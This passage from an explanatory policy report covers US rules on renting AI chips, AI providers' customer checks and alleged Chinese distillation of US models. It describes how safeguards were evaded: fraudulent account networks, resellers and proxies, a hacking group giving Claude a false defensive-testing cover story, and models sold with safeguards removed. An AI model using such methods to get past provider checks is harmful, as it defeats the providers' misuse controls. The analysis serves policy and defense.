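For past deals, the reinterpretation may be the most expensive part of the rule. Under it, companies that supplied Southeast Asian data centers serving mainly Chinese clients from late 2023 may have needed licenses all along. The National Law Review mocks this as retroactive lawmaking, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

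The objection seems strong because BIS had told the public twice that computing capacity was outside the regulations, and the 2023 rule did not expressly withdraw that advice. BIS's view is plausible where a Chinese company paid for the chips or had a data center built for its sole use, since "for an entity" naturally describes such a deal. It is much weaker for a site that rented 55% of its capacity to a Chinese company a year after buying the chips. A company in that position may earn leniency by reporting to BIS, but it may also be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognize. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before they report.

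### Rentals from several providers, and from American ones

The threshold applies to a single data center or to linked ones, so nobody adds up what a company rents from unrelated providers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of four independent operators, it would have 2,800 chips totaling about 44 million TPP. No operator would have crossed the threshold or would need to know about the others.

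This gap matters less for training one large model than for work that divides easily. Chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, so training would be slow across four separate buildings on ordinary connections. If the operators joined their sites with faster connections, the sites might become linked data centers, whose totals count together. But a company can run a finished model for millions of users, or carry out many small experiments, on separate clusters with little loss of efficiency.

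Banks face a similar problem with customers who break up a large cash deposit to stay below a reporting threshold. American law makes this a crime and requires banks to send their reports to a single agency that can compare them. The November 2026 rule has no such collection point for rentals. Suppliers keep their files until BIS asks for them, and operators below the threshold don't have to report to anyone. The customer reports that Egan and Heim proposed would help if the reporting threshold were well below the licensing threshold. For now, BIS can send an "is informed" letter about a particular renter if it learns of one from other sources.

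A Chinese company can also rent chips in the United States. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply to a chip that an American company installs in Virginia. The note on customer checks likewise refers to foreign data centers. An American cloud company that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer needs a license if the chips are in Osaka, but this rule doesn't require one if they are in Virginia. Other restrictions can still apply, such as the ban on Americans supporting foreign weapons programs.

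Computing power rented in Ohio is less worrying because American agents can search the building, subpoena the records and order the operator to cut off a customer. But they must first know whom to look for, and the 2024 proposal on customer identification would have been the way to find out. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced it in June 2026 and said it would give providers the legal clarity to come forward, but a provider that never checks its customers will have little to report.

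### Doubts about BIS's authority

It is unclear whether BIS may regulate rentals at all. Its power over dual-use exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale questions whether that law supports every part of the rule. BIS had also promoted a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it may lack that authority.

BIS answers that the rule regulates chips, as its rules always have. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since sending advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company already requires a license wherever the company is. On this view, serving Chinese customers is an end use of the chip, as missile production is an end use of a pump, and the EAR have long restricted end uses and changes of end use abroad.

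This defense works best for new sales. A supplier that ships 2,000 chips to a data center it knows will rent them to a Chinese AI developer is exporting for a forbidden purpose, and the license requirement applies to that export. The demand that existing data centers get a license within 90 days is harder to defend, because nobody is exporting anything in those cases. There, BIS seems closest to regulating the service itself, which it had advised was not subject to the EAR.

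A court may not settle the question soon, because the 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency's rules. The question may first come up when a company defends itself against a penalty. Most companies would rather not take that risk, and the threat of losing access to American chips could make the rule effective abroad even if its legal basis is shaky.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act. The House has passed the bill, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. BIS could then regulate the rental directly, without having to identify an export or transfer. The bill had not become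 law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it is enacted first.

The annual defense bill may supersede BIS's rule. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the bill, and the Act also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a version lawmakers circulated in November would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. That would be stricter than BIS's rule, which allows unlimited rentals below the threshold and considers applications above it. The data center would still have to identify its Chinese customers.

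## Customer duties for access to AI models

A company that doesn't need to rent chips can instead pay to use a finished AI model over the internet. The model runs on the provider's computers and returns an answer in seconds or minutes. Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open an account with most providers. Businesses usually connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send thousands of requests automatically.

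A model provider is in much the same position as the Texas distributor, because both deal with strangers who want a product with military uses. Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sending those researchers advanced chips would have required a license, but sending them answers generally doesn't, since BIS's advice that computing capacity is a service rather than an export seems to cover a model's answers too.

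### What companies check and what the law requires

American model companies check their customers mostly by choice. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before giving them API access to some of its models. One ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. That limit probably does more than the ID itself, because it slows down anyone trying to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), these are the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

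AI companies limit their models' riskiest abilities to selected customers. OpenAI has given some organizations, including British banks, a specialist model called GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because attackers might use it to break into computer systems, the Ukrainian news site iPress reported, citing Politico. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also run filters that block help with biological weapons, and it can exempt vetted customers who do legitimate research. These tiers resemble licensing, since there are few applicants and staff can review each one. A bank is much easier to verify than a recently registered importer.

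Sanctions bar Americans from serving people and companies whose property the Treasury has frozen, any company they own at least half of, and most customers in a few embargoed countries. The EAR also forbid Americans to support foreign weapons programs. A provider that serves a sanctioned customer by mistake can face a civil penalty, so it has a reason to check its customers, but no general American rule requires it to establish who they are.

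| Step | Who does it | Does US law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a person or organization | OpenAI for some models, Anthropic for some types of account | No |
| Refusing whole countries | Anthropic does not sell access in China | Only for embargoed countries, which do not include China |
| Refusing companies because of their owners | Anthropic | Only if sanctioned parties own at least half |
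| Vetting customers for cyber or biology work | OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Monitoring requests for misuse | Anthropic, among others | No |

The November 2026 rule on remote access puts its duties on chip suppliers and data centers, though it can also affect a model company that rents chips abroad and has Chinese customers.

### Anthropic's ownership ban

Before September 2025, Chinese companies could get around Anthropic's ban on sales in China by signing up through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally prohibited this. The company argued that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The new rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions Anthropic does not serve, according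 to the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first public move of its kind by a major US AI company and said it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

BIS issued its affiliates rule later the same month, with a similar threshold. Anthropic's ban is much wider because it applies to owners based in any unsupported region, while BIS's rule applies only to owners on a restricted-party list. As written, Anthropic's ban covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company mostly owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely. Anthropic could keep its ban when BIS suspended the affiliates rule.

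Finding a customer's owners is as hard for AI model providers as it is for distributors of goods. But a provider that opens accounts online in minutes knows less about a new customer than a distributor that has exchanged emails with one for weeks. Experiments by Findley and colleagues showed that people can still form companies without identification, and an account in such a company's name would not reveal a Chinese owner.

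### The distillation accusations

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems, but breaking those terms is ordinarily a breach of contract, not an export violation.

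In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
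| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fit its published product plans |

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

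According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and premium subscriptions that many people shared. StepFun allegedly spread its requests across a pool of employees' accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that some requests passed through cloud companies and other middlemen that removed identifying data, and that traffic switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

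Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by NDTV.

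There is strong evidence that these companies got access they weren't supposed to have, because Anthropic could trace accounts to named employees and other AI companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It is less certain how much the access helped. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory points out that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it got through distillation, which is a fair criticism of the figure but doesn't show how much the data helped.

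The advisory describes the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld reads as an inference rather than a documented finding. The distinction makes little practical difference to a provider, because its terms bar these companies whether or not Beijing knew.

### What a provider can see

A maker of converter chips learns nothing about them after they leave the warehouse, but a model provider handles every request and can study the pattern of use for as long as the account stays open. It can also close the account within seconds. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, it could see MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

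Providers can also look for red flags in how customers use a model. The advisory recommends looking for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately rather than gradually, and for groups of accounts whose activity is synchronized. Anthropic found that a request could look harmless on its own, such as one asking the model to act as a careful data analyst, but suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

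However, no single account needs to stand out. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a programmer using an AI coding tool could reach in days. A rule requiring identification only from users with more than 1,000 exchanges would have missed the average fraudulent account. Rented chips are easier to police with a usage threshold, because a developer training a large model needs hundreds or thousands of them in one place.

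Closing accounts mainly raises the price of getting answers:

added cost per answer = cost of a new account ÷ answers obtained before the provider closes it.

If a fraudulent account costs $5 to set up and yields 670 answers, it adds less than a cent to the cost of each answer. At 3 cents each, 16 million answers cost about $480,000, and replacing accounts adds another $120,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. To make the accounts cost more than the answers, the provider would have to push the price of a new account above $20 or close each one after fewer than 170 answers. Identity checks help raise the price, monitoring helps close accounts sooner, and the effects multiply. If accounts cost five times as much and yielded a fifth as many answers, the added cost would rise 25-fold, to about 19 cents an answer. These prices are invented, and long coding sessions cost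 far more than 3 cents, but the example shows why banned accounts would simply be replaced, as Anthropic describes.

The provider also can't take an answer back. In a 2024 paper that NDTV describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. So few answers don't show up as unusual volume. Anyone who later receives such a file benefits from the answers without having been a customer.

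Monitoring can also catch customers who lie about what they are doing. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign that it attributed to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude's coding tool to find weaknesses in computer systems and steal credentials (reported in Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*). The operators made a false end-use statement to the product itself, telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The group had got past Anthropic's sign-up checks, and Anthropic stopped it by monitoring its activity.

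### Resold access

Chinese users can also reach American models through resellers. The September advisory describes a gray market of services known as transfer stations, which sell access at a fraction of the official price. Shared subscriptions probably account for some of the discount. Most subscribers to a fixed-price monthly plan use only part of their allowance, but a reseller can use all of it by sharing one plan among many users.

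A provider that sells through a reseller knows the reseller as its customer but can't see who buys from the reseller. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A provider that bans the network therefore also cuts off people who had no part in distillation, perhaps including Chinese users who want an uncensored model. A House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries even after American companies tightened their controls, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

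Criminals use the same market. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attackers used each. An attacker who buys from a reseller goes through no identity check, and a provider that notices the attack can identify only the reseller's account.

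The NCSC also said that the weaknesses under attack were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Better defenses therefore probably do more against ordinary cybercrime than a customer check that attackers can pay to get around.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the US government briefly treated an AI model as a dual-use good. As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created classification 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers do not publish the weights. Sending the weights to any country required a license, with exceptions for trusted companies.

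The agency's two main reasons were that advanced models could help people without expert training develop chemical or biological weapons, and that they could support cyberattacks and military intelligence. The weights were also the part of a model worth stealing, because a model's general design is often public but reproducing its weights takes an enormous training run. BIS wanted to let American developers store weights abroad to serve foreign customers quickly, but only under strict security.

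Weights are much easier to divert than chips. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and copying the file leaves the original in place. An inspector who found the weights at the licensed location would still not know whether someone had copied them. The control therefore depended on securing the data center, and end-use checks after delivery could have added little.

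4E091 controlled the file of model weights, so it would not have stopped distillation by someone who only sent requests to the model and received answers. Companies never had to comply with it in practice, because BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule the month compliance was due to begin. According to Holland & Knight, the classification disappeared with the rest of that rule in November 2026, along with a related provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

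The control never covered open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download, and the EAR generally don't apply to published information. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. A license requirement would have made little sense for either kind of model, since a buyer BIS turned down could download one that was as good.

The developer of an open model has no customer to check, because whoever downloads the model can run it on their own computers. The developer sees none of the requests and can't cut anyone off. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If a user rents chips to run the model, the nearest thing to a customer check is at the cloud company. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models are approaching the hacking abilities of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and that underground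 markets sell models with their safeguards removed. Distillation may speed this up. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights.

### Should the law require customer checks?

Supporters of a legal duty can argue that a company acting alone gives up revenue when it turns away Chinese-owned customers, while a less careful competitor can take the business and the concealed recipient still gets a good model. A law would put every American provider under the same obligation. It could also help providers share information. The networks that Anthropic found spread their requests over the company's own API and outside cloud platforms, so no single company sees a whole campaign. Anthropic already shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.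 The September advisory asks the whole industry to do the same, but SecureWorld points out that it doesn't specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

Just Security, an online law journal, published an argument that company defenses aren't enough and that the government should use the Entity List and sanctions against the companies behind distillation. An Entity List entry restricts goods, software and technology, so it would make chips harder to get, but the EAR would probably still allow a listed company to buy a model's answers. Blocking sanctions also cover services, so they would make it illegal for an American provider to serve the company at all. But these companies were allegedly already using other people's accounts to conceal their identity, and sanctions would not make them easier for a provider to identify.

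Privacy is the main objection to checking every customer's identity. People ask AI models about illnesses, divorces and political opinions, and an identity check ties those conversations to a name. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. People in countries that punish dissent would have the most to fear from such a leak.

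Cost is a smaller objection to checking business accounts than to checking the general public. At $1.50 a check, verifying 100 million users would cost $150 million, mostly for people who use a free version and have no interest in distillation. A determined company could still pay people to lend their names, as StepFun's alleged use of employees' accounts suggests.

The harm from wrongly refusing customers is harder to estimate. Because fraudulent accounts are a small minority, most alerts will involve honest customers, as they do when exporters screen names. A provider that wrongly flagged 1% of 10 million accounts would affect about 100,000. Companies that send unusual volumes of similar requests and researchers who test models for a living would be flagged disproportionately often.

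One recommendation in the advisory would make these mistakes worse. The agencies suggest that providers quietly give suspected distillers poorer answers, for instance with less reasoning, because a customer who knew about the change could switch to another route. They want providers to tell legitimate researchers about such changes, but providers can't reliably tell the two groups apart. The Next Web objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to know. An importer can at least explain itself or buy elsewhere when a distributor refuses its order. A provider should have to tell a business customer that it has limited the account, even if that warns some distillers.

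These objections are weaker against narrower duties. The law could require providers to verify anyone who gets a model with unusual cyber or biology abilities, as some already do voluntarily. There are few applicants, most have a public record, and anyone wrongly refused can still use the ordinary model. The law could also require authorized resellers to identify their large customers and pass that information on when a provider finds abuse. This duty would not reach the transfer stations, which already break the providers' terms, but it would make an unauthorized reseller easier to tell from a legitimate one.

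Even a narrow duty to check customers is useful only while closed models can do things that open ones can't. If an open model can do the same work a few months later, the checks delay access by those few months. That delay can give a hospital or power company time to fix its software before attackers get the same tools, but it would do little to hinder a military laboratory that can wait.
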